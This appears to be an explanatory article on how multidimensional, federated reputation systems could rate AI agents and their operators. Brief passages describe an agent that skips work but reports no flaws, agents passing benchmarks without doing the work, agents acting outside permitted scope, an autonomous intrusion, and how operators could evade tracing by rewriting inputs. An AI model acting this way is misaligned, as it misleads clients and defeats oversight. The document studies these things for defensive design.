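# Multidimensional reputation systems for AI agents and their operators across federated networks

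## What these reputation systems do and whom they rate

A reputation system collects judgments of how people, companies or programs have behaved and publishes the result, so strangers can decide whether to deal with them. Buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay have rated each other this way since the 1990s, and developers are now building similar systems for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that acts for someone, such as by doing paid work, calling software tools or dealing with other agents. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a paper on one of the new agent directories, adds that an agent has memory and can start actions "without continuous human supervision". Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change, replace or stop it.

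A multidimensional reputation system keeps separate scores for separate qualities, such as accuracy and safety. A federated one lets independently run networks use each other's scores. Both features make the system harder to design.

### An agent that nobody on the network knows

Agent A, an invented example, translates documents and occasionally checks software for security flaws. Its operator, P, registered it on a network, North, where clients have rated 40 of its translation jobs (36 good, 4 bad) and 2 of its security audits (both good). A second network, South, must decide whether to have A carry out a security audit. Nobody on South has dealt with A or P.

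North and South are federated networks, meaning that their members deal with each other but no single authority governs both. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) describes much the same situation in what it calls open multi-agent systems, where agents come and go freely and belong to owners with different aims. It concludes that these agents are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, that none of them can know everything about its surroundings, and that no central authority can control them all. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) poses the same problem for AI agents with wallets, which have to find one another, judge each other's reliability and trade without any earlier relationship.

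North holds a reputation for A, meaning the shared record of its past conduct and the scores computed from that record. South has to settle a question of trust, which is one party's own decision to rely on another for a given task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that the delegating party sets for each task, so an agent with a high reputation can still fall short for a high-stakes job. Huynh and colleagues instead treat trust as a probability, one agent's estimate that another will perform a certain action. The difference matters to a builder because a network can publish a probability, but the decision to rely on an agent also depends on what the client stands to lose, so the network can't publish that decision. Two clients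 on South could read the same record of A and choose differently if one wants an audit of a hobby site and the other an audit of a payment system.

A single number would also hide differences within A's record. A dimension is one quality scored separately, such as accuracy, reliability or safety. A context is the kind of work a score refers to, such as translation or security auditing. If North pooled all 42 ratings, A would have 38 good ones, or about 90%, but that figure would describe its translations almost entirely. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* illustrates dimensions with an airline, whose good reputation summarises separate reputations for having sound planes, not losing luggage and serving decent food. Travellers weigh these differently, and some do not care about the food.

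The number of ratings also matters. If ratings are honest and jobs do not influence each other, an agent that botches half its audits would still get two good ratings in a row one time in four, while an agent that botches half its translations would get 36 or more good ratings out of 40 about once in eleven million tries. Even under those generous assumptions, North's record is strong evidence that A translates well but very weak evidence about the work South needs.

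### Prediction and incentive

South wants A's record so that it can predict how A will perform. The same record gives P a reason to be careful, because a botched audit would show up in it and lose P later work. Jurca's *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* calls these the signalling and sanctioning roles of reputation.

They correspond to two ways a market of strangers can fail. The first is hidden quality, a problem the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* gives the example of an Airbnb host who knows that the flat is defective and does not say so. A record of past stays helps the next guest avoid that flat. The second is hidden action, which economists call moral hazard. Quality then depends on what the seller does after the deal, where the buyer cannot watch, so the record has to change the seller's behaviour. According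 to *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007), if feedback truthfully exposes cheating, later clients punish it and cheating stops being rational.

A small auction game in Dellarocas (2003), *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, shows how this works. A seller promises high quality, takes the winning bid, and then chooses what to send. Low-quality goods cost the seller nothing and are worth 1 to the buyer; high-quality goods cost 1 and are worth 3. If each buyer buys only once and knows nothing about earlier sales, the seller always sends low quality. Buyers expect this and bid 1, so the seller earns 1 per sale. A seller who could make a binding promise of high quality would earn 2 per sale.

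A public record can replace the binding promise. Suppose buyers see every past outcome, bid 3 while the record is clean, and never bid more than 1 after a single bad delivery. Cheating then earns the seller 3 today instead of 2, a gain of 1, but lowers the profit on every later sale from 2 to 1. If the seller values each sale at a fraction δ of the one before, the later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when that sum is at least 1, which happens when δ is at least one half. A seller about to leave the market has a δ close to zero and no reason to avoid cheating.

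The argument depends heavily on accurate ratings. When buyers sometimes rate good work badly or bad work well, one lapse barely changes anyone's opinion of the seller. Dellarocas reports a theoretical result that in such noisy conditions a strategic seller's reputation eventually collapses.

eBay gave researchers a chance to see how the idea fares in practice. Formal contractual guarantees did not back its sales, and in one five-month data set that Dellarocas cites, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once, so most sellers had little prospect of repeat custom to keep them honest. Across 14 studies a seller's feedback did seem to affect prices and the chance of a sale, though the studies disagreed about which parts of it mattered. Buyers' comments were 99.1% positive. Dellarocas leaves open whether buyers were afraid of retaliation or sellers were in fact behaving well. If sellers were behaving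 well, the two jobs of reputation were getting in each other's way, because an incentive that works on nearly everyone produces a record in which nearly everyone looks the same.

With AI agents, prediction and incentive can concern different parties, which is a reason to rate both the agent and its operator. A forecast of the next audit is about A's model, instructions and tools, while an incentive has to reach someone who loses by a bad score. Tomašev and colleagues write that a damaged reputation limits an agent's future earnings and so gives the agent a reason to act reliably, but those earnings usually go to the operator. Under ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard with public registries for agents, an agent's payment address is initially its owner's address. If a system scored only A, P could retire A and start again under another name. Scoring only P would lump P's translator together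 with any other agents P runs.

Sometimes the client is to blame rather than the agent or its operator. Tomašev and colleagues note that a trustworthy agent can lose reputation for faithfully carrying out a malicious client's instructions. They want market audits to separate failures of execution from bad instructions, so an agent's rating is incomplete without some record of what the client asked for.

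### From auction sites to agent registries

eBay opened in September 1995 and had 49.7 million registered users at the start of 2003. Its feedback score was the same for every reader. Researchers soon proposed refinements for online marketplaces: a system named Sporas added a measure of how reliable a score was, and another, Histos, made the score depend on who was asking and how that person had rated others.

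Around 2001, Sabater and Sierra's ReGreT model let an agent combine its own experience with that of its group, and gave a newcomer its group's reputation by default. It also calculated general reputations by combining weighted specific ones, and gave each value a reliability score that rose with the number of ratings and fell as they disagreed. In 2003, the EigenTrust algorithm applied reputation to peer-to-peer file sharing, where computers exchange files directly, without a marketplace.

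FIRE followed in 2004 and added certified reputation, which consists of references an agent gathers from past clients and shows to new ones. It combined these with direct experience, witness reports and rules about relationships such as common ownership, giving more weight to more reliable sources.

In the FIRE paper's simulated market of 100 service providers, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using Sporas. Huynh and colleagues assumed that every agent reported honestly, so the result doesn't show how well FIRE works when agents lie. A later thesis on the model, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, added a way to judge reporters' credibility. Huynh and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of references, which is that a rational agent shows only its best ones. The invented agent A could show South its two good audits, but if a third had gone badly, P would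 have had every reason to leave it out.

These models long predate the agents that now need them. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) date the current phase from November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents find and message each other, followed in April 2025. Both protocols cover how the parties communicate but, as Xiong and colleagues observe, not whether they should trust each other.

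Registries, which are directories for looking up agents, came next. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares several, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a managed directory for a company's own agents, and the NANDA Index, whose designers envision many linked registries across platforms and organisations. At first these projects focused mostly on finding and authenticating agents. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposal for a fuller identity record, notes that NANDA does not fully define how to aggregate reputation or keep a history of verified tasks. ERC-8004 went live on the main Ethereum network on 29 January 2026 with an identity registry and a separate reputation registry for client feedback. It also includes a design for a third registry that would hold independent checks of an agent's work.

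*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. ASPERN's *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, a little-known data site, shows 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations but found a readable description for only 22% of them.

Neither total is a count of working agents. Registering an identity takes one cheap transaction and doesn't require running an agent. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file with a live service address for only 3% to 15% of entries, depending on the blockchain. Payments are a better sign of activity. x402, a protocol for paying through ordinary web requests, handled over 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. That figure does not show how many payments went to registered agents or how many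 were for real work.

### Identity checks, certificates and proofs

Besides A's reputation, South could ask for an identity check, which would establish that the program it is dealing with really is A. In Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a draft specification, such a check confirms that the agent is linked to an internet domain, that its registration is current, and that whoever is answering holds the right cryptographic key. An agent with a terrible record could pass all three checks. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door.

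Reputation systems need a way to identify agents, since ratings have to attach to something, and how to do this is far from settled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a late-2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent implies for the people it acts for. The answer directly affects how much a record of A should disclose about P and P's clients.

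In certification, a recognised body tests A or inspects how P built it, then signs a statement that A has a certain skill or meets a certain safety standard. From that statement, South would learn that A could pass on the day of the test. Ratings cover A's later work for clients who were not examining it, and they keep accumulating after P changes the model.

A cryptographic proof concerns a single piece of work. Tomašev and colleagues describe techniques that let an agent prove that a specific program ran correctly on a given input, without revealing the data. If South required A to run a particular scanning program, A could prove with certainty that it had done so, but the proof would not show that the scanner was the right tool or that the software had no flaws the scanner could not detect.

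*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a classification by Hu and Rong that lists proof, reputation and stake as separate grounds for trust between agents. Stake is money an agent or operator forfeits for misconduct. A network can combine these, and it needs reputation less when it can easily check the work. Tomašev and colleagues note that a client can delegate work such as mathematical proofs with almost no trust, because a machine can verify the answer, but open-ended work requires a trusted agent or expensive supervision.

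A security audit falls between the two. A client can confirm a flaw that A reports, but a flaw that A missed may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. South therefore has good reason to want a track record, but also reason to doubt the one it has, since the two North clients who rated A's audits as good may have had no way of knowing what A overlooked.

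## Choosing which qualities and kinds of work to score

A pooled score can hide what South needs to know about agent A and, worse, steer a client to the wrong agent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a marketplace for software work, where two agents compete to audit a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain. The contract handles $10 million.

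Suppose agent α has done 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate under automated tests. Agent β is newer and has done 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, and 30 security audits, at 85%. Human experts reviewed the audits. A system that pools every job would show 92% over 500 jobs for α and about 87% over 80 jobs for β. Agent α would have the higher success rate and the longer record, although it has never done an audit. Ten security tasks on α's record would not establish that it is good at audits if only automated scanners had checked them, because an agent can satisfy a scanner and still miss what an expert would find.

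Chishti and colleagues propose reputation cards, which are separate histories for separate types of work. Each card draws on a log of events, and each event records the agent, the task, how someone checked the result, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The security card summarises only security events, giving more weight to recent work and rigorous checks. When the audit job comes up, the system ignores both agents' debugging cards and favours β. It can turn α away or demand a larger deposit, and α can build a security card by taking smaller jobs under expert review.

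Chishti and colleagues propose this without running an experiment, and their numbers are only illustrative (85% of 30 audits is 25.5, which isn't a whole number). The example shows how a pooled score can pick the wrong agent, but not how often that happens. Ignoring the debugging record altogether also seems too strict. The same underlying model often does both jobs, so a good debugger is probably more likely to audit well than an agent with no record at all. But debugging is weak evidence of auditing skill, and in a pooled score 500 debugging jobs will far outweigh 30 audits.

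Some evidence from human ratings also favours separate scores. *The Value of Multi-dimensional Rating Systems* used a natural experiment on TripAdvisor and found that restaurant ratings varied more and fell over time when diners could give only a single score. The proposed explanation is that separate scores give later diners more accurate expectations, so fewer are disappointed or surprised.

### What splitting costs

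A network can split a reputation record by context, as reputation cards do, by dimension, or by both. Tomašev and colleagues describe one model that replaces the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. They also suggest a safety score based on how well an agent follows set protocols.

Splitting ratings by context leaves fewer ratings in each, because each job belongs to only one context. Agent A's 42 ratings become 40 for translation and 2 for auditing. If North also split the translations evenly among eight language pairs, each pair would have five ratings. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets five good ratings out of five only 59% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time does so 8% of the time. The error in an estimated success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so dividing a record evenly into ten contexts makes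 the error in each about three times as large.

One client can rate the accuracy, speed and safety of the same job, so scoring several qualities need not require more jobs. In practice, though, many reviewers skip the extra questions. In *HotelRec* (2020), a collection of about 50 million hotel reviews, every review had the mandatory overall rating, but only 71.3% rated any specific aspect, such as service or cleanliness. Reviewers who do answer may not think hard about each question. In *The value of rating diversity within multidimensional rating system* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues studied 1.7 million hotel reviews and noted that itemised ratings take effort, so users tend to give every item the same score. Reviews with varied scores were more useful to readers, mainly when the review was negative.

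North can limit the loss by recording jobs in detail and publishing scores for broad groups until a narrower group has enough ratings. It can merge two language pairs later, but it can't separate them if it didn't record the languages. The same is true of dimensions. North's clients rated A's two audits only as "good", so no later analysis can recover what they thought of A's speed or thoroughness.

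Contexts also need shared names. Chishti and colleagues point out that no standard machine-readable vocabulary exists for describing task types and checks. If one client tags a job "security-audit" and another tags the same kind of job "code-review", the evidence is split between the two tags, as already happens in ERC-8004 feedback.

Splitting a score is only worth the effort if the separate scores can differ. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank had a panel rate ten platforms for building agents on nine dimensions in three kinds of work: credit risk, document retrieval and process automation. Microsoft's scores were almost the same in all three. Its platform may have been equally good at each, or the panel may have formed one opinion and applied it to all three.

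### Three lists of dimensions

Rating each extra dimension takes some effort, so it helps to ask what each one measures. A dimension might measure competence (whether the agent does the work well), honesty (whether it truthfully reports what it did), safety (whether it avoids harmful or unauthorised actions) or merely availability (whether it responds, how fast and at what price). *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) explains that trust researchers often use a similar division into ability, integrity and benevolence (concern for the interests of the person relying on the system).

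The table sorts three published lists this way. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, proposes a draft format for signed trust scores. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture for linking agent registries.

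| List | Competence | Honesty | Safety | Availability and cost | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn | accuracy | none | safety | latency, cost, reliability, token efficiency, context efficiency | none |
| AGTP-TRUST | none | none | behavioural history, compliance | none | provenance, attestation, peer reputation |
| Trust Fabric | resilience | none | policy compliance, secure execution, containment | none | behavioural predictability, provenance and attestation |

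Some of these placements are debatable. Reliability in Cairn, for example, could mean that a tool gives good results or only that it works when called. Most of Cairn's list is about speed and cost, which makes sense for a service that helps agents choose tools. Two of its dimensions are specific to AI. Token efficiency measures how much text a model has to process to finish a task, and context efficiency measures how much of the model's limited working space a tool takes up.

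AGTP-TRUST covers evidence best. Provenance measures how well an agent has proved its identity, and attestation measures the quality of the evidence about what it ran. Both help a client decide how far to believe the rest of the record. Behavioural history includes exceeding a budget, acting outside the permitted scope, and escalating a decision at the right time. Peer reputation is a placeholder for outside opinions, which could concern any quality. An agent could score well on most of this list and still do poor work. Hood calls the catalogue a placeholder and warns issuers against relying on compliance with their own policies, because such a score shows whether the issuer trusts the agent rather than whether the agent behaves well.

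Balija and colleagues measure behavioural predictability by looking for anomalies in an agent's logs, so an agent that misses the same flaw in every audit could still score well. Secure execution means running the agent's code in an isolated environment. The operator usually arranges that, so the secure execution score may belong in P's record more than in A's.

None of the three lists includes honesty, which is a serious gap for audits, where an agent could skip half the files and report that it found no flaws. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers one way to fill this gap. After an agent takes a benchmark test, the method checks whether the outcome contradicts the agent's claim of success. It separately checks whether the agent earned a passing score or reached it without doing the work. The method requires a saved record of the agent's steps and a grader that can be run again.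 A real audit usually has the record but no such grader, so an expert would have to make the comparison.

A field study by Chard and colleagues shows the risk of combining honesty and competence in one score. They had a language model rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. About a tenth of the agents had a mean score below 0.35 out of 1. In that group, good faith still averaged 0.73, while reasoning quality averaged 0.23, and the most common criticism was low effort. A network that used only the mean score might have banned these agents as malicious. However, three comments are a small sample for judging good faith, and a skilled deceiver would presumably have scored well on it.

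### Writing a definition that raters can use

A dimension needs a definition as well as a name. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) calls an agent reliable if it produces a correct and complete result when given a legitimate goal. *A Trust Layer* uses the same word for scores that stay in the same band when the agent repeats a task. An agent that failed every time would be reliable only by the second definition. If North used one definition and South used the other, they could exchange reliability scores without noticing that they were measuring different things.

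A usable definition gives the unit, the range, which end is better, what particular scores look like in practice, and who is in a position to observe the quality. North might define four dimensions for security audits like this, in an invented example where every score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

| Dimension | Unit | What the levels mean | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | share of known serious flaws that the agent reported | 1.0: all; 0.5: half; 0.0: none | an expert who audits the same software |
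| Honest reporting | false statements about the work done | 1.0: none; 0.5: minor overstatement; 0.0: claimed a check it never ran | a reviewer with the agent's logs |
| Staying in scope | actions outside the client's permission | 1.0: none; 0.5: read data only; 0.0: changed something | the client, from access logs |
| Turnaround | hours from order to report | 1.0: up to 24; 0.5: 72; 0.0: 168 or more | the network, from its own clock |

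The last column matters most for A. A's two audit clients probably could not judge completeness, so if North asked them about it, their answers would mostly reflect how convincing the report was.

It is easy to confuse whether a high number is good or bad, because low numbers are good for delay and cost but bad for accuracy. Cairn scores every dimension from 0 to 1, with higher always better, so a latency score of 0.9 means fast. It also describes in writing what the levels of its overall score mean, from 1.0 for a flawless interaction down to 0.0 for a harmful one. For token efficiency, the rater gives the measured quantity next to the score, such as about 18,000 tokens used against a baseline of about 10,000. Keeping the raw figure is sensible because another network with a different baseline can then calculate its own score.

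The format also has to distinguish a bad score from a missing one. In AGTP-TRUST, "null" means that the issuer defines a dimension but has no value for this agent, while omitting the dimension means that the issuer does not compute it. If a client's software turned "null" into 0, it would penalize the agent for work that nobody had measured. A score of 0.5 differs from both, since Hood recommends a value between 0.4 and 0.6 for a new agent with little evidence.

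Written levels help raters agree with each other, but raters who agree can still be inaccurate. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes that used scales with written examples of behaviour. Independent raters agreed significantly, but they were too lenient and let their general impression of an employee affect the separate scores.

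### When one impression colours every score

Psychologists call this last problem the halo effect. It can leave a network with seven columns of scores that contain little more information than one.

*Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* (Zhao, Luu and colleagues, 2020) analysed average scores for 212,933 providers on the US website Healthgrades. Patients had rated four qualities of the doctor, such as listening and explaining, and three of the office, such as cleanliness and ease of scheduling. The doctor scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98 and the office scores at 0.84 to 0.88, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly. One underlying factor accounted for 84% of the variation in all seven scores, two accounted for 93%, and a third added almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues think it unlikely that doctors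 are uniformly good or bad, and conclude that the website should ask for just two scores.

Professional evaluators also seem to have trouble scoring qualities separately. In the bank's comparison of agent platforms, eight of the nine dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of scores moves together, was 0.98 out of 1. Ali and colleagues estimate that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". The exception was ease of use, with a correlation of 0.66. The panel had watched live demonstrations, which may show ease of use more directly than memory or planning.

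Some of this overlap is probably real, since a well-built agent is likely to be good at several things. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* cautions that removing a halo can do more harm than good when the general impression is accurate. Separate ratings can also carry separate information. Safari (2025), in *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation*, compared the written reviews and star ratings of 83,043 Airbnb listings. Guests' comments about cleanliness correlated at 0.63 with the cleanliness stars and at an average of 0.46 with three other ratings. For check-in, the correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.32.

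Many ratings of agents will come from other AI systems, whose ratings also show halo effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models grade student essays on several criteria. In a like-for-like comparison, no model showed a larger halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human graders, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved. Requesting the score for each criterion separately cut the median halo in a group of cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. The models were not the newest, but this method is easy to test on newer ones.

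With human raters, Ali and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, which is to have different people score different dimensions or to score them in separate sessions. They also want evidence specific to each dimension, such as logs or memory records, instead of a general demonstration. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that paid online raters gave less varied scores when they judged several criteria at once, probably because of a halo effect, which is another reason to avoid long forms. North would do better to ask A's clients one or two questions about what they saw themselves, and take turnaround and scope violations from logs.

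### Putting the scores back together

A client with several scores for each agent still has to choose one agent, so many networks will want to publish a composite score. Asking raters for an overall score is risky. IESE Business School's *Starry right?* (2021) reports on seven experiments in which answering questions about separate dimensions changed people's overall rating, even when those dimensions had little to do with their satisfaction. It suggests that platforms calculate the overall score themselves.

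The usual calculation is a weighted average, which weights each score by its importance. Its weakness is that strength in one dimension makes up for failure in another. For example, a hypothetical agent other than A might score 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for speed and 0.30 for safety. With equal weights its average is 0.73, which looks respectable. Doubling the weight on safety only lowers it to 0.63. To push the average below 0.6, safety would need about 54% of the total weight, and the composite would then reflect little of the agent's accuracy or speed.

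Taking the minimum solves that problem, since the agent would score 0.30. But a safe and accurate agent with 0.30 for speed would also score 0.30, and a client who needs the work next week may not care about speed. The minimum also tends to fall as more dimensions are added. If an agent's true quality were 0.8 on each of ten dimensions, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.1, the lowest score would average about 0.65.

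A required floor is more selective. The client sets a minimum for each dimension where failure is unacceptable, rejects every agent below it, and ranks the rest by weighted average. A safety floor of 0.6 excludes the agent with the 0.73 average but keeps the slow agent. Ali and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for banks. A platform must first pass a set of gates, including correct authorisation, complete audit records and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Platforms that pass every gate are scored by Σ w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>, where x<sub>d</sub> is the score on dimension d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w<sub>d</sub> is the dimension's weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how risky the work is. The bank had not tried the gates when it compared the ten platforms.

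*AgentAudit* (2026) builds a similar rule into the composite. It adds up ten weighted scores on a scale of 0 to 100, but caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. With equal weights, an agent with 95 on nine scores and 30 on security would get 88.5, while the same agent with 29.9 on security would get 30. Any such threshold creates a sudden drop, which is a reason to check how much evidence supports a score close to it.

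Weights are harder to justify than floors because they depend on what the client wants. Balija and colleagues would vary them by task, counting signed evidence more heavily for payments and consistent behaviour more heavily for data analysis. Hood lets clients apply their own weights to the published dimensions. A builder can also test how much the choice of weights matters. When Ali and colleagues recalculated the bank's results with weights that favoured governance, and then developers, all ten platforms stayed in the same three tiers, though some changed places within a tier. This stability is only limited reassurance, because almost any weights will give the same result if a halo effect makes scores nearly identical across dimensions.

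If the invented agent's operator could withhold its safety score of 0.30, and the network averaged the remaining scores, the composite would rise from 0.73 to 0.95. A network that requires a minimum score should therefore reject agents whose score is missing as well as those whose score is too low. Agent A would fail such a test on South because North has never measured its safety. P would have to arrange a supervised trial or another check before A could bid for the audit.

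## Tying scores to the agent and to its operator

Suppose A passes a supervised trial and gets the safety score it lacked. A month later, P replaces A's language model. A's name and payment address stay the same, but South's clients would now be hiring a program that nobody has tested. Whether the trial result still counts depends on what the network attached it to.

### What a score can attach to

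*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) divides an agent into six parts: the model's weights, the code that coordinates the work, stored memory, the prompt, the tools the agent may use, and whatever it is currently processing. An operator can change each part separately. A network can score the model alone, the whole configuration, one running copy of it, or the operator.

A score for the model gathers evidence quickly because many agents share the same model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Hu and colleagues cite, found that most of the agents it covered relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. But two agents with the same model can have very different instructions and tools, so the model's score is weak evidence about either agent's work. A model's hash, a short code computed from its weights that changes if the weights change, has a similar limitation. Ramil, Al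 Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that all agents built from one release can have the same hash, so it identifies only the group they belong to.

The configuration is closest to what a client wants to predict, since it includes everything P chose when building A. But it is hard to decide when a change makes it a new configuration. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) separates an agent's identity (its stated properties and commitments) from its memory, which the agent can revise, and from a versioned "body" of actions, policies and procedures. An authorised update may create a new version of the identity, but an untrusted request must not. North could adopt a similar rule. A would stay the same version after remembering a new client, but would become a new version if its audit procedure were rewritten.

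P may run many copies of A at once, and one might read malicious text that the others never see. Scoring each copy would isolate the damage, but a copy that exists for ten minutes will never collect enough ratings. Records of individual copies are more useful for investigating incidents than for ranking agents.

The operator usually outlasts all of these. Its score has the opposite weakness to a copy's: plenty of ratings, but from many different agents.

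In practice, ratings often attach to an account or a wallet, which may not match any of the four. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for computing reputation from payment histories, warns that sharing a wallet mixes agents' histories, and suggests giving each agent its own key under the main account. Some identities have no working agent behind them. Xiong and colleagues recommend that registries hide these placeholders from searches and attach no reputation to them.

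Some developers would also score an agent's parts. *The wrapper problem*, a post on a developers' forum, proposes that a code-analysis tool should earn its own score from the audits it contributes to. A new agent would start from the scores of its declared parts, then gain or lose according to how well it combines them. The post acknowledges that dividing the credit is hard. The standard method, the Shapley value, averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. For ten parts, an exact calculation needs the agent's performance under 1,024 combinations. An agent could also declare a good tool and never use it. One reply suggests a less demanding test that keeps the model and tools fixed and compares different prompts or routing on the same tasks.

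If North logs the operator, version, model, tools and running copy for every job, it can publish scores for the version and the operator now and calculate others later.

### Linking an agent to its operator

A score for P helps clients only if they can tell which agents P runs. Safety guidance for AI agents increasingly calls for traceable identity, which means giving each agent a unique identifier that others can verify and credentials that are limited in scope, expire, and cannot pass to another agent. Clients can then check whom they are dealing with, investigators can connect an action to an agent, and someone can intervene when the agent malfunctions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds that existing work has not fully solved how to verifiably bind user, code and responsibility, so a builder has to combine several partial methods.

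The simplest option is a link to an internet domain that P controls, which an identity check can confirm automatically. This is informative when the domain belongs to a well-known company, but much less so when P bought it only recently. Domains can also change hands.

Identity documents give a stronger link. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which a registrar checks the operator's government credentials and biometrics, verifies the agent's code, and may require a deposit. The registrar could keep P's name private and give the network a permanent pseudonym, which is enough to connect P's agents with each other. Scoring a named person also raises legal questions that scoring a program does not. Documents are weaker evidence when the operator is a shell company, because its papers can be genuine while the people behind it stay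 hidden.

An operator uses a signed delegation credential to state what its agent may do. Ramil and colleagues separate ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible person, from delegation, which lets it act for a limited time. Their example is a trading agent whose credential lasts one year and allows trades of up to $50,000. P could sign a credential that lets A audit software on South for three months. A client would then know that whoever holds P's key had authorised A, but would still need a domain or documents to find out who holds the key.

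Proof of personhood establishes that a distinct human controls an account, without necessarily revealing which human. Methods include biometric checks and "pseudonym parties", where each person present at the same time receives one credential. If each person gets one main key and each of their agents gets a key derived from it, an operator cannot easily pose as a hundred unrelated operators. Leibo and colleagues warn that poor people might sell their credentials to AI agents, and suggest making credentials non-transferable. That would prevent a sale, but it's hard to see how it would prevent someone from renting out access to an account.

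### Tracing an agent after an incident

These methods work when the operator registers honestly, but an agent that causes harm may have false credentials or none. In 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous intrusion into its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were linked.

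*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why tracing is difficult. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, which is visible to the company hosting the agent's language model. That company, however, doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. To connect the agent's actions to the account, an authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a message, and notes when the agent reads it. The company then searches the inputs it logged around that time for the signal and identifies the account.

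If the operator isn't trying to avoid being traced, the investigator can plant a made-up reference number as the signal. In the experiments, an exact search found every planted number that reached the model, although some were lost when software summarised or cleaned up a page first. An operator who expects tracing can destroy the numbers by rewriting all incoming text. To trace such an operator, the investigator plants a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a message's tone and topic or a page's layout and purpose, and the vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain most of those features.

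Chocron and colleagues tested this with five planted features in three settings. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knew every feature the investigator might use, but not which five were planted.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
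| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Conversations are short, so a well-informed operator can remove most of the features. In another test with nine features, targeted rewriting still left 84.7% of conversations traceable. The rewriting also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, which would make the agent worse at its job.

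The false matches matter more for a reputation system. If 10,000 sessions were active during the search, an error rate of 10.6% would put about 1,060 innocent sessions on the list. A stricter rule cut the error rate for web pages to 2.0% but found only 86.3% of the marked sessions. North should therefore treat a match as a lead for an investigator and not lower anyone's score on that basis alone.

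The method also requires the vendor to keep logs and cooperate, and it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers. A successful trace leads to an account, which may be in a false name. The detection rates may be somewhat inflated, because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text.

### Passing blame and credit between levels

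Suppose A misses a serious flaw in an audit. Its scanning tool may have failed, P may have removed a better tool to save money, or the client may have withheld half the files. A's score should fall if any part of its configuration, including its model and tools, caused the miss, because the next client will get the same configuration. P's score should also fall if P could reasonably have prevented the failure. If the client withheld files, neither score should fall.

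A malicious client makes this harder. Suppose a client falsely claims to own a website, asks A to audit it, and uses A's careful report to break in. To distinguish the client's abuse from a failure by A, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, North could have clients sign their requests and agents keep copies. North could then record a competent audit for A and a serious violation for the client.

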